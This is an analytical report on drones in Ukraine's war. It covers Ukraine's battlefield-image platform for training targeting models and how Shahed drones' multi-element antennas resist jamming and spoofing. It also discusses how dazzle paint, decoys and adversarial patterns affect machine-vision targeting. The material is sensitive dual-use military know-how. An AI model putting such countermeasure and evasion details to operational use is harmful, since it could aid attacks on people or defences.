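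Recorded footage also limits any test of steering, because the camera goes where the original pilot took it. If a new model would have turned left at a line of trees, there is no footage of what the camera would have shown next. Engineers can check frame by frame whether the model keeps its mark on the target, but they would need a simulator or a real aircraft to see how a small error in one frame leads to a miss two seconds later.

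An ally that tests a model through Avengers Labs can learn how well the software works with the dirt, smoke and bad cameras of this war, which it could not easily learn on a peacetime range. If the model fails, the ally's army has good reason to reject it. A pass is weaker evidence, because everything that depends on radio or on the aircraft's own movement still has to be tested.

### Why Ukraine keeps the footage

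Ukraine keeps the data under its own control partly to protect soldiers, but Steckler and Winter-Levy argue that this also gives it bargaining power. A country that hands over a valuable dataset has less to offer afterwards, while partners who must come back to use it have to maintain the relationship. A single centre in the defence ministry controls access and can change or withdraw permission. Because the war keeps producing new footage, a partner that leaves will have models that go out of date.

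Steckler and Winter-Levy do not think Ukraine could refuse access to its data. It depends too heavily on its partners for the threat to be believable, and carrying it out would hurt Ukraine most. But it can give its partners more to lose by abandoning it. Those partners also need data. Steckler and Winter-Levy estimate that American warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, and quote the chief technology officer of the US Naval Surface Forces as saying that the navy captures "minuscule percentages" of it.

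Steckler and Winter-Levy concede that battlefield data loses value as warfare changes, that the United States and Israel have combat data of their own, and that synthetic data is improving quickly. They also concede that partners may invest in alternatives if Ukraine restricts access too tightly. They still expect Ukraine's advantage to last for some time. American and Israeli footage comes largely from overhead surveillance and from operations against much weaker opponents, so it is a poor substitute for a record of two armies fighting each other with drones.

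The Danish terms also suggest a limit to Ukraine's leverage. Danish developers can use the results of training models on the platform in their products, so the trained model presumably leaves the platform even though the pictures don't. A company then already has much of what it wants from the data, and Ukraine's leverage depends on how quickly the model becomes outdated. A partner could leave with little loss if Russian vehicles look much the same in two years, but it would keep needing new data if they changed every few months.

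Ukraine wants more from its partners than leverage. It aims to put machine vision on every front-line drone as soon as possible, and the Odessa Journal presents cooperation with foreign companies as a way to get there faster. Ukraine therefore gains from letting partners test their models properly, since its own soldiers may be the first to use them. Offering a sealed test set and a table of errors would weaken its bargaining position very little. Giving each ally a permanent copy of the test pictures, which an independent laboratory would ideally have, would weaken it more.

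### The objection to learning from combat footage

Some people object to training military AI on battlefield data at all. The OECD's *Ukraine Grants Defense Firms Access to AI Platform for Autonomous Military Drones* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, cites concerns about harm from AI-driven weapons. It is weak evidence of what anyone thinks, because an AI wrote the summary and the OECD says such entries do not represent its official views. Still, infantry is one of the platform's target classes, so companies are using pictures of soldiers, some of whom may have died moments later, to train machines to find other soldiers. The labels also depend on the judgement of whoever made them. If an operator mistook a farmer for a soldier, a model can learn the mistake and repeat it on thousands of drones.

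The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine describes two common uses for models trained on the dataset. The first is terminal guidance towards a target that an operator has picked. The objection is much stronger against the second, in which a drone enters a designated area, finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". The ministry does not explain whether that logic includes a person's approval.

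The work may also spread beyond the war. According to the UK government, the first British pilot project uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor that protects military bases from "protestors and hostile actors". The government suggests airports, prisons and railways as later customers. Detecting footsteps is very different from attacking people with a drone, but Britain was already planning a use against protesters on the day it signed the agreement.

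The reply is that both armies already use such drones, and that a model trained on poor pictures will make more mistakes than one trained on good ones. A developer without combat footage has to rely on images from parades, exercises and computer-generated scenes, in which tanks are cleaner and easier to see. Steckler and Winter-Levy say that synthetic data cannot yet reliably replace combat footage. This is a good answer for a drone whose operator has already chosen a tank, because better recognition makes the drone less likely to swerve into something else.

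More training images solve less of the problem when a drone searches for targets on its own. Suppose there are 5 military and 95 civilian vehicles in its area, and its software recognises 90% of the military ones and mistakes 5% of the civilian ones for targets. On average it will pick out 4.5 military vehicles and 4.75 civilian ones. Training on more pictures of tanks might raise the 90% recognition rate without lowering the 5% error rate, which determines how many civilians are in danger.

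An ally could measure that 5% on Avengers Labs if the footage contains enough civilian vehicles and someone has labelled them. The ministry's published list has only military targets. If the model mistook an unlabelled car for a tank, an ordinary test would count the error as a false alarm, just as it would if the model had mistaken a bush for a tank. The tester would not know how many of the false alarms were vehicles with people in them.

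## What has the war shown about jamming and spoofing drones?

Evidence of how drones behave when they lose their signals comes mostly from wreckage, Ukrainian officers and official counts of the drones Ukraine stopped. The images in Avengers Labs cannot show this behavior. An article by Major Smaha in the April 2026 SAG-U and NSATU newsletter follows the longest-running case, the Shahed, through each change the two sides made.

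### The Shahed's antennas

The first Shaheds flew a programmed route with no radio link to an operator, so satellite navigation was the only signal Ukraine could attack. Ukrainian specialists examined wreckage to learn how the drones navigated, and Ukraine fielded Pokrova, an electronic warfare system that disrupts satellite navigation over large areas. Smaha describes Pokrova as suppressing the satellite signals, while Terzi and Khomovska, in a 2026 report for the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research centre, describe it as large-scale spoofing. It may do both, and an ally imitating it on a test range would need to know, because a receiver can resist jamming and still accept a false signal.

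Russia countered jamming mainly with the controlled reception pattern antenna (CRPA), which has several elements and reduces its sensitivity in the directions from which jamming comes. According to Smaha, Shaheds carried antennas with four and eight elements until the end of 2024, 12 from early 2025 and 16 from that spring. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* (the Geran is the Russian version of the drone) gives its own chronology. Militarnyi's *Does Russia have another manufacturer of “Kometa”?* (2025), whose title refers to the Russian make of antenna, describes Chinese antennas from drones that came down in Ukraine.

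| Elements | Smaha's dates | Dates from CSIS and Militarnyi | Most jammers it can suppress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Until the end of 2024 | Iranian model from 2022, Kometa from mid-2023 | About 3 |
| 8 | Until the end of 2024 | Circular Chinese model by January 2025, Kometa by about June | About 7 |
| 12 | From early 2025 | Chinese model in March 2025, Kometa by about June | About 11 |
| 16 | From spring 2025 | Chinese model in March 2025, Kometa by the end of the year | About 15 |

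The dates differ partly because two factories were making the drone. The one in Izhevsk relied on Russian antennas, while the one in Alabuga imported Chinese ones, so a new 12-element Kometa could appear after a 16-element Chinese model. A test range therefore needs several antennas to represent the Shahed of 2025 and a way to swap them quickly. CSIS describes a drone that Ukrainian forces shot down on 15 October 2025, a week after a worker had installed its satellite receiver, whereas a NATO analysis takes at least six weeks.

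### Why 16 elements call for 16 jammers

A signal from one side reaches the elements of an antenna at slightly different times. With two elements, the receiver can delay one copy of a jammer's signal until it lines up with the other, then subtract it to cancel the jamming. Satellite signals from other directions don't line up after that delay, so some of their strength survives. Engineers call the direction of cancellation a null.

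With N elements, the receiver multiplies the signal from each by an adjustable weight and adds up the results. To cancel one jammer, it needs weights that satisfy

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ = 0,

where each *a* describes how that jammer's signal arrives at one element. Every further jammer adds another equation of this kind. N jammers in different directions give N equations for N weights, and in general the only solution is to set every weight to zero, which also removes the satellites. The receiver must keep one degree of freedom to hear anything at all, so it has N − 1 left for nulls. Park and Seo (2020), in *Single-Antenna-Based GPS Antijamming Method Exploiting Polarization Diversity*, state this rule for a typical GPS array.

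They also note an exception for some jammers that transmit a continuous wave on a single frequency. A receiver can filter these out by frequency without using a null, so it can handle more than N − 1 jammers in total. The limit also applies to directions rather than individual jammers. Five jammers on one distant hill are close to a single direction for the drone, so one null may suppress most of their power.

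To overwhelm a 16-element antenna through the number of jammers, a defender needs about 16 of them in clearly different directions, all reaching the drone at once. This is why Smaha stresses overlapping coverage from several sides. Militarnyi's *How Shahed Locks Onto Targets* points out that adding elements to an antenna is easier than building more jamming sites across a country, and that the network would eventually need a jammer on almost every house.

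The other approach is to jam with more power, because no null blocks a signal completely. According to Militarnyi, a typical antenna might weaken several jammers by 50 decibels each or a single one by 80, which are factors of 100,000 and 100 million. A strong enough beam still gets through, but it has to point at the drone, and Shaheds arrive in large numbers from all sides. This approach is therefore better suited to protecting a single site, such as a power station, than a whole province.

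An antenna's performance depends on how its elements are arranged as well as how many it has. CSIS cites what appears to be a 2024 Russian technical report that attributed Ukraine's high interception rate to a flaw in the eight-element Kometa. Its designers had apparently placed two four-element modules side by side, and the report recommended a circular arrangement instead. Ukraine's monthly interception rate had risen from 77% in February 2024 to 97% in May. The link between the flaw and that rate is tentative, because the rate includes drones shot down by guns and missiles and it is unclear whether Shaheds carried the faulty model. Still, testing a jammer against a copy with the right number of elements in the wrong arrangement could make the jammer look more effective than it is.

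A test with one jammer shows almost nothing about how well a 16-element antenna resists jamming. A useful test adds jammers from new directions, one at a time, until the receiver loses its position, then repeats the run at higher power.

### How far a jammed Shahed misses

A Shahed without satellite signals falls back on inertial navigation. Smaha puts the resulting error at about 5% of the distance flown. If jamming covers the last 40 kilometres, the drone can miss by up to about 2 kilometres (0.05 × 40).

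That figure is plausible. The propeller-driven Geran-2 has a top speed of about 240 kilometres an hour, so it covers 40 kilometres in ten minutes. In that time, a constant sensor error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of 1.8 kilometres, close to the 2 kilometres given by the 5% rule. But the two calculations give different results for the newer jet-powered versions. At twice the speed, the flight takes five minutes and the sensor produces an error of only 450 metres, while the 5% rule still gives 2 kilometres. Rozouvan (2026) reported in August how common the jets had become, in *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages*. It would therefore be worth measuring their drift separately before applying Smaha's percentage to them.

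Even a brief gap in jamming can make a drone much more accurate. Militarnyi explains that a jammed Shahed holds its last altitude with a barometer and its last direction with a compass, and recalculates its course if it regains the satellite signal even for a moment. A gap 10 kilometres before the target would cut the miss from 2 kilometres to about 500 metres. A drone that only holds a compass heading also drifts in a crosswind, and a wind of 3 metres per second would push it 1.8 kilometres sideways in ten minutes. Testers who don't record the wind may therefore attribute a miss to jamming when the wind caused it.

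A 2-kilometre miss would save an isolated power station, but in the middle of a city the drone would hit something else.

On a drone with a camera, software that matches the view to stored terrain images can keep the error from growing with the length of the jamming. If a pilot can watch the video and steer, a drone that arrives 2 kilometres off course may still be close enough for the pilot to see the power station and turn towards it. How far the drone misses then depends on the picture, the pilot and the radio link.

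Russia added such a link in stages. CSIS traces it to a Shahed from November 2023 that had a 4G modem taped to its tail fin. The modem probably reported the drone's position over a Ukrainian mobile network. If the reports stopped, Russian planners could guess where the air defences were. By June 2025 almost all Gerans carried a standard version of the link.

The larger change was the mesh radio, which Smaha dates to spring 2025 and CSIS to that summer. Each drone relays signals for the others, so commands and video can pass along a chain between an operator in Russia and a drone deep inside Ukraine. If one drone drops out, the signal can take another route. Some Gerans flew in circles just to act as relays. By early 2026 every series of the drone was using the network.

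The mesh link between drones gives Ukraine a new radio signal to jam, but it is hard to block because signals can take several routes. If a drone has three routes and jamming blocks each one half the time, independently, the drone loses all three only one time in eight. In practice, one jammer can affect several neighbouring drones, so a drone would lose all three routes more often than that. The network also needs enough drones close together. A test range that flies a single copy of a Shahed has no mesh to test, so its jammer will look more effective than it would against a large raid.

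The Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (2025) lists 16-element antennas and cameras with modems among the reasons strikes had become more effective. But the first reason it gives is that many of the targets were near the front or the border, which shortened the flight. A shorter flight would help even a drone with an old antenna.

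Russia has since put jammers on its Shahed drones. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* reports that the jammers are meant to protect Shaheds from Ukraine's cheap interceptor drones. An ally that tests an interceptor against a target without a jammer is now testing it against an older version of the threat.

### What the 40% figure leaves out

Smaha reports that electronic warfare accounted for about 40% of the Shaheds that Ukraine counted as destroyed in 2025, not of all those launched. For example, if Russia launched 1,000 and Ukraine counted 800 as destroyed, electronic warfare would have stopped 320, or 32% of the launches.

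It also doesn't show how many more drones would have reached their targets without jamming. Two nights from 2024 illustrate the problem. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones "lost" due to EW increased to 45%* reports an analysis by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a research group in Washington, based on Ukrainian Air Force figures. On 2 October, Russia launched 105 drones. Ukraine shot down 78, and 23 were "lost" to electronic warfare. On the night of 1 December, Russia launched 110. Ukraine shot down 52, and 50 were "lost".

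ISW found that the share of drones lost to electronic warfare rose from 22% on one night to 45% on another, but the total number Ukraine stopped barely changed, from 101 to 102. Jamming may have stopped drones that gunners would otherwise have shot down. That would save ammunition, a valuable benefit for Ukraine, but it would not protect more targets. The December total also included decoys, and two nights are a small sample.

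An annual average also mixes drones with 12- and 16-element antennas, with and without cameras, and in strong and weak jamming. It doesn't separate jamming from spoofing or show where the "destroyed" drones came down. Until a change in 2026, Ukraine's statistics could omit a drone that crossed a region without hitting anything, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Air Force fundamentally changes how it tracks Russian Shaheds* (2026). It is unknown how much this affected the 40% figure.

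Other official figures don't settle the matter. In Ukrinform's *Over 50% of Russian aerial targets neutralized by EW systems*, Maksym Skoretskyi, who heads electronic warfare for Ukraine's Ground Forces, claimed that electronic warfare neutralized more than half of Russian aerial targets. That claim covers all aerial targets, not just drones, and comes from the head of the branch it credits. Romanenko (2026), in *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*, reported an Air Force estimate that interceptors made up 30% of kills by the end of that winter. The two shares probably have different bases, because otherwise less than 20% would be left for every missile, gun and helicopter in the country.

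More recent counts are even less informative about jamming. *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports a single figure for jet drones that Ukraine "shot down or jammed". *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) gives 77% for jet drones and 91% for other drones during a week in November. Speed probably explains much of that gap, but jamming could explain some of it.

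Any of these percentages would be a poor pass mark for an allied jammer. A tester would learn more from 50 individual flights if Ukraine recorded each drone's antenna, the jammers within range, the last good satellite fix and where the drone fell.

### Spoofing, and the drones that turned back

Jamming prevents a Shahed from determining its position, while spoofing gives it a false position that it uses to navigate. If a drone flying west is 100 kilometres short of its target but accepts a false position 20 kilometres beyond it, the autopilot will turn the drone round and fly it east, away from the target, while its instruments appear normal.

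According to Terzi and Khomovska, spoofing made some drones lose their location during the Russian attack of 5 September 2024, and made others leave Ukrainian airspace by turning back towards Russia or flying to Belarus. A turn alone would be weak evidence of spoofing, since some drones are programmed to return to the last place where they had a good signal. But Terzi and Khomovska add that people in Ukraine see their position jump on their phones during air-raid alerts. Jamming alone would normally make a phone lose its position, so spoofing seems the better explanation.

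Defenders can turn a drone away more easily than they can choose where it goes. Terzi and Khomovska write that spoofing can sometimes steer a threat away from populated areas. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser on defence technology, said that electronic warfare cannot direct a Shahed towards a specific area (*Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically*, The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026). Both can be right if defenders can push a drone off its route but can't control the rest of its flight.

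The bigger antennas have made spoofing more attractive. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, reports that Russia's better satellite receivers pushed Ukraine from plain jamming towards false coordinates and corrupted data. *GNSS Jammer and Spoofer Mitigation via Multi-Antenna Processing* (Elmiger, Marti and Studer, 2025) explains that many anti-jamming methods cancel the strongest incoming signals. These methods can let a spoofer through because it imitates a satellite, using codes that are public for civilian signals.

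An antenna with several elements can also help detect a spoofer if the software uses it. Real satellites are spread across the sky, while a single spoofer sends all its false satellite signals from one place. Elmiger and colleagues designed a receiver that measures the direction of each signal and rejects those that don't fit the known positions of the satellites. It worked against jammers and spoofers together, but only in simulations and with a stationary receiver. Counting the antenna elements on a wrecked Shahed doesn't show whether its software does this.

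Testing for spoofing requires different measurements. A spoofed receiver may never report a fault, so engineers have to track the drone independently, for example with radar, and compare its true position with the one it recorded.

A similar trick has worked on control links. An officer of Ukraine's 112th Territorial Defence Brigade, call sign "Secret", told Laichter and Moroziuk (2026), in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, that the brigade's operators had pretended to be the Russian pilot and sent a drone a command to reconnect. The drone disconnected from its real controller, failed to find another and fell. This worked only "for a time", which is a good reason to record the date of every such result.

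Secret's unit has also exploited how some drones respond to a lost link. These drones turn back when the jammer is on and come forward when it is off, so the crew can keep them circling until they run out of fuel. A test-range copy with the right radio but the wrong lost-link program would behave differently. Secret showed the reporters maps in which Russian drones began to fly around the unit's position after it deployed its system. The detour used extra fuel, but a count of drones destroyed wouldn't include those drones.

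### Small drones near the front

Loss rates for small drones are even harder to establish. The 7th Air Assault Corps' *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025) claims that the Ukrainian corps suppresses up to 95% of enemy drones, including FPVs. Because the claim is "up to" 95%, it may describe only the best day or sector, and the corps published it in a tribute to its own specialists. The tribute doesn't say whether the total includes undetected drones. No independent rate appears to be public.

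There is better evidence that jamming restricted what drones could do. ISW's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) argues that for three years, dense electronic warfare and air defences had stopped both sides from using aircraft or drones to cut off the area just behind the front. By August 2025, Russia had partly overcome these obstacles by changing its drones and tactics.

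Drone operators first responded to jamming by changing frequency. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, jammers shrank in 2023 from truck-mounted systems weighing several tonnes to devices of 1 to 30 kilograms, and both sides listened for the frequencies in use to jam those specifically. If a drone can use ten times as many frequencies, a jammer that tries to cover them all has a tenth of the power for each. In open air, that cuts its range by a factor of about three, for example from 1 kilometre to about 300 metres. Secret expects soldiers to identify unfamiliar signals and try out countermeasures themselves. A test with fixed settings leaves out that skill, and its results are valid only for the frequencies in use at the time.

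The second answer was to stop using radio. A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin cable that carries the commands and video, so jamming cannot break the link and there is no radio signal to detect. Kostiuk and colleagues write that Ukraine experimented with the idea from 2022 but struggled to scale it up, and that Russia expanded production from November 2024. Russian models usually reach 10 to 25 kilometres, with some reports of 50 and even 65. The cable adds weight and makes the drone slower and harder to control, and if the cable is cut, the drone is lost.

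Kostiuk and colleagues write in their summary that fibre-optic drones made the electronic warfare race obsolete, but later write that they "partially neutralized" electronic warfare equipment, which fits the evidence better. Radio drones remain in use, and jammers still work on them. But a single loss rate is less useful when a force flies both types, because a jammer that stops 95% of radio drones stops only 47.5% of a force in which half the drones use fibre. Testers have to report results separately for radio and fibre-optic drones, and include some way of stopping a drone physically.

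The third answer to jamming is automated terminal guidance, which still uses a radio link for most of the flight. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video that Russian forces reportedly intercepted from a Ukrainian drone. The signal drops out several times. Then the drone locks onto a target, the on-screen message changes from "Aim" to "Attacking", and the drone flies on without the pilot. One video can't show how often this works. According to the article, the software also can't pick out a vehicle's weak points.

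Jamming can defeat a drone that locks on to its target by camera if it cuts the control link before the drone locks on. If a jammer on a truck cuts the link at 700 metres, it defeats a drone that can lock on only at 500 metres, but not one that locks on at 1 kilometre. Published estimates of lock-on range include both distances. Engineers should therefore measure the distances at which the drone loses its link and locks on, because a record of hits and misses alone would not show why the jammer worked. Allied drones face the same problem, and the German HX-2 has had trouble with jamming in Ukraine.

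### Kyiv in December 2026

On 2 December 2026, Russia attacked Kyiv and its suburbs with 29 jet-powered drones, killing nine people and damaging four apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German Embassy. Beskrestnov wrote that the city had one electronic warfare "dome" against satellite navigation and another against radio control, and that Shaheds were now using their own guidance systems and striking practically at random (UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*).

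If Beskrestnov is right, jamming worked as intended on both links and the drones still found targets. But he made that assessment on the day of the attack, and the pattern of damage could also be explained by drones drifting off course without satellite navigation and coming down across the city, with no software choosing a target. Wreckage could help decide between the two explanations, since a drone with no camera can't have picked out a building. A test range could go further by flying the same drone under the same jamming, first with its lens uncovered and then with it covered. If the impacts are equally scattered around the same point both times, drift is enough to explain them.

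## What has the war shown about deceiving machine vision?

Truck crews in a war can't cover a drone's lens as a tester can, so they can only change what the camera sees. In late May 2026 Russian crews began doing this with paint. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* repeats a 30 May Defense Express report about a KamAZ truck covered in contrasting geometric stripes. Two days later, *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) described at least two patterns on KamAZ and Ural trucks, one with broad, fairly straight zebra stripes and another with leaf-like swirls. Both covered most of the vehicle, including the wheels and tyres.

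The paint appeared while Ukraine was attacking Russian supply traffic up to 200 kilometres behind the front. One of the drones it used was the Hornet, a polystyrene aircraft from a company owned by former Google head Eric Schmidt. The Kyiv Independent reports that the Hornet costs $5,000 and carries a 5-kilogram warhead. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, the drone's software may flag an object, the operator selects it, and the drone dives on it without further steering. A Brave1 spokesman told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike.

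### Why stripes might work

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the images the model was trained on. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy said that a model learns to connect colours, patterns and textures with a label. A model trained on Russian trucks may therefore have learned to recognise them by their dark green paint or the letter Z on the door, as well as by the shape of the cab. Stripes hide the green and break up the outline. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, where Humphreys works, calls this dependence on a few specific features "brittleness".

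The striped trucks exploit the model's narrow definition of a military truck. Developers could broaden that definition, but De Cubber warned against this. A detector trained on military buses should not label school buses as military too. Ukraine is hunting trucks on roads that civilians also use, so software that accepts anything with a cab and six wheels would endanger other drivers.

Humphreys expected any one paint job to work only briefly. Once developers have retrained the model on thousands of images of striped vehicles, it should recognise them, and the Russians will need a new pattern. How long retraining takes is uncertain. CSIS reports that the makers of Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies aircraft by sound, need about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type. Collecting pictures of striped trucks might take longer because there were few such trucks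 at first, although developers can look for pictures in Avengers Labs.

Repainting a truck takes perhaps a day, and the swirls appeared within days of the first stripes. Ukraine can therefore keep up only if training on one pattern also helps with the next. Newdick considers it unclear how hard an endless series of patterns would be to overcome. Newdick also points out that the paint could backfire. Nothing else on the road looks like a zebra-striped truck, so developers could train a drone to look for the stripes.

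### No published effect on hits

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of hits on striped and plain trucks. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) reports that Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on 3 June that the paint would not stop Ukrainian forces from burning the vehicles. Kolesnyk gave no figures, and he had reason to dismiss the paint even if it worked. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) quotes the pro-war Russian channel Military Informant, which also thought the stripes unlikely to affect current algorithms but said that only use in practice would show whether they did.

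Even a large effect on the software might barely change the number of hits, because people also watch the video. Suppose the software flags 60 of 100 plain trucks and operators spot half of the other 40, for a total of 80. Painting stripes on the trucks cuts the software's share to 30. If operators still spot half of the rest, the total falls to 65. But stripes also make a truck much more conspicuous to people. If operators spot 70% of the trucks the software missed, the total is 79, almost the same as without the paint. The same paint would halve the number found by a drone searching without a pilot, from 60 to 30.

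Videos of burning striped trucks can't show whether the stripes deceive machine vision, because they leave out the trucks that drove past unnoticed. To find out, Ukraine would have to review its drone video and record how each truck in it was painted, whether the software flagged it and whether a person did.

### Detectors and trackers

Most methods of deception affect a detector, which recognises kinds of object, differently from a tracker, which only follows the pixels it is given.

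Camouflage such as paint, branches and nets hides the features that a detector has learned, so its confidence score may fall too low for an attack. A tracker only needs the selected patch to stand out from the background and change little between frames. A net that matches the ground can make the tracker lose the patch, but zebra stripes on a truck probably help the tracker by adding contrast. At worst for the attacker, the tracker might mistake one stripe for the next and shift its aim half a metre along the truck, but the drone would still hit it.

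An older case of camouflage against software dates from August 2023, when satellite images showed Russian bombers with tyres on their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the following year that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on top. Moore did not say that this had ever caused a weapon to miss a bomber.

A decoy imitates the features that a detector uses to identify a target. A tracker offers no protection, because once someone has selected an inflatable tank, the drone will fly into it as readily as into a real one. The clearest reports of success are of decoys fooling people. Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't*, published in early 2024, reported that fake HIMARS rocket launchers and radars routinely led Russian drone operators and artillery officers to waste ammunition. CSIS writes that inflatable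 tanks and false artillery also confuse algorithms, but its discussion of decoys gives no example.

An infrared camera detects heat from engines, exhausts, tracks and sun-warmed surfaces, even in the dark. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) explains that special coatings can reduce the contrast between a vehicle and its background, or break up its heat pattern so that the detector no longer finds the expected shape. Lower contrast also makes a warm patch harder for a tracker to follow, and a nearby fire might draw the tracker away.

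Ordinary paint may do little against infrared cameras. According to RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a page from the London defence institute, the paint's effect depends largely on how a drone combines its ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint reduces heat or comes with thermal camouflage. Neither Newdick nor RFE/RL reports any thermal covering on the striped trucks. Heat can also expose a decoy. The thermal camera on the American X10D reconnaissance drone lets operators judge whether a vehicle has been running recently, according to CSIS. An inflatable tank would need a heater to pass that check.

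Thick smoke hides a vehicle from both a detector and a tracker, but a detector recovers more easily. A truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves about 70 metres during five seconds of smoke. A detector can then search the whole picture for it, but a tracker that only compares pixels may have settled on the edge of the smoke. Infrared often passes through smoke that blocks visible light, so a thermal camera may keep the truck in view. Newdick's survey of Russian vehicle protection includes logs, cages, nets, spikes and tyres, but no smoke, so the effect on AI-enabled drones described here is inferred from how cameras work.

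**Evasive movement.** Swerving is probably more useful against a pilot than against software. Ukrainian pilots told CSIS of signal delays of two to three seconds. A vehicle at 80 kilometres an hour covers 44 to 67 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering towards a place it has already left. At 25 frames a second, the same vehicle moves less than a metre between the frames processed by a tracker on board the drone. According to CSIS, one widely used Ukrainian targeting module, the VGI-9, can hit targets moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. A drone with onboard tracking is therefore more likely to be limited by how tightly it can turn. Movement has little effect on a detector that examines each frame separately, unless it blurs the picture.

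*Sniper shot*, an item on the Ukrainian site Censor.NET, describes a Hornet hitting a buggy that was trying to manoeuvre at high speed. The item credits the operator's skill, so it isn't clear whether software steered the last part of the flight. A unit would also have little reason to publish its misses.

### Are algorithms easier to fool than people?

Breaking Defense wrote in early 2024 that machine-vision algorithms had "proven even easier to deceive" than Russian operators. CSIS reported in 2025 that AI-powered software "counters decoys and camouflage", which can fool the human eye. Such software should help drone crews waste fewer weapons on decoys if CSIS is right, but would lead them to waste more if Breaking Defense is right.

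Breaking Defense gives no data or named source for its claim. The same article has some evidence that early targeting software worked badly. The journalist David Hambling noticed that recent videos from Russia's Lancet no longer showed a box around the target or the words "target locked", and concluded that Russia had withdrawn the feature. Three drone experts found this plausible, though nobody outside Russia could confirm it. But software can fail for many reasons, and nothing in the videos connects the withdrawal to decoys.

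CSIS relied on interviews, some with companies that sell the software, and doesn't report a test in which a drone had to distinguish a real tank from a decoy. The study also lists decoys and camouflage among the most pressing problems for automatic target recognition, and describes engineers frequently retraining their models to keep up. So the claim in its summary is more optimistic than its own account of the problem.

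Both claims could be true of the same model, depending on the decoy. A model trained on thousands of pictures of one inflatable tank might detect a missing track that a tired operator overlooks on a poor screen. The same model might do worse on a new kind of decoy than the operator, who can ask why a tank is standing alone in an open field. An ally would learn more by testing a model both on decoys from its training data and on new ones, and reporting the two results separately.

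Distance also affects whether a decoy works. CSIS reports an average recognition range of 1 kilometre, up from 300 metres, and ZIR, a Ukrainian company, says its module locks on from 1 kilometre. Recognising a vehicle at that range is easier than telling whether it is real. A truck that covers 3 pixels on the 60-degree camera described earlier would cover only about 33 through a lens with ten times the magnification. If the details that expose a decoy are visible only at 200 metres, a drone that locks on at 1 kilometre and never checks again will attack the decoy.

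The same limit applies to the stripes. If each is 30 centimetres wide, it becomes narrower than a single pixel beyond about 170 metres with the 60-degree camera, and the stripes begin to blur into grey. The detector would then be processing an image of a grey truck. A Hornet may carry a better camera, and a zoom lens would make the stripes visible again. It's hard to say whether the pattern appears in the image the software analyses without knowing the lens and the distance.

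### What physical camouflage does in experiments

Most laboratory work uses adversarial patterns, which a computer designs by repeatedly changing colours until a chosen model becomes less confident. The Russian crews presumably chose their stripes by eye. In most experiments the pattern is only edited into a picture, so printing and distance do not degrade it.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) tried to include those limits in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They measured which colours their printer could produce, designed a decal for the roof of a vehicle, and tested it in simulated views from 19 to 63 metres up. Against a model that labels every pixel, the decal's success rate from nearly overhead fell from 69% at 19–30 metres to 4% at 50–63 metres. The decal stopped working once the camera was more than 60 degrees from straight down.

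The decal hardly affected ordinary detectors, which draw boxes around objects. Shrestha and colleagues compared it with an unoptimised decal of the same size and found that the optimised pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points to the success rate. Between half and nine-tenths of the apparent effect came from having any decal on the roof, whatever its pattern. An ally that tests camouflage without such a comparison may attribute to the pattern an effect that a plain sheet would also have produced.

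Shrestha and colleagues then printed the decal and photographed two die-cast vehicles with and without it. In the 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated altitudes, the decal never hid a vehicle. This does not prove that it never works. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 21 failures in a row is

(1 − *p*)²¹,

which falls to 5% when *p* is 13.3%. Any lower rate remains plausible, including the 12.1% from the simulation. Three more failures would have been just enough to exclude the simulated rate, if the photographs were independent. They came from only seven poses, so the real evidence is weaker than 21 pairs would suggest.

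Other researchers have had more success by covering the whole vehicle. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a camouflaged 1:18 scale model car deceived three families of detectors in 66% to 73% of physical tests, at various angles and distances. The success rate was lower than in simulation, mainly because the simulated scenes did not closely match the real ones. Unlike a roof decal, a full covering is visible from the side, which may partly explain the difference from Shrestha and colleagues' results. However, testing a model car on a table is very different from trying to detect a muddy truck through a cheap camera.

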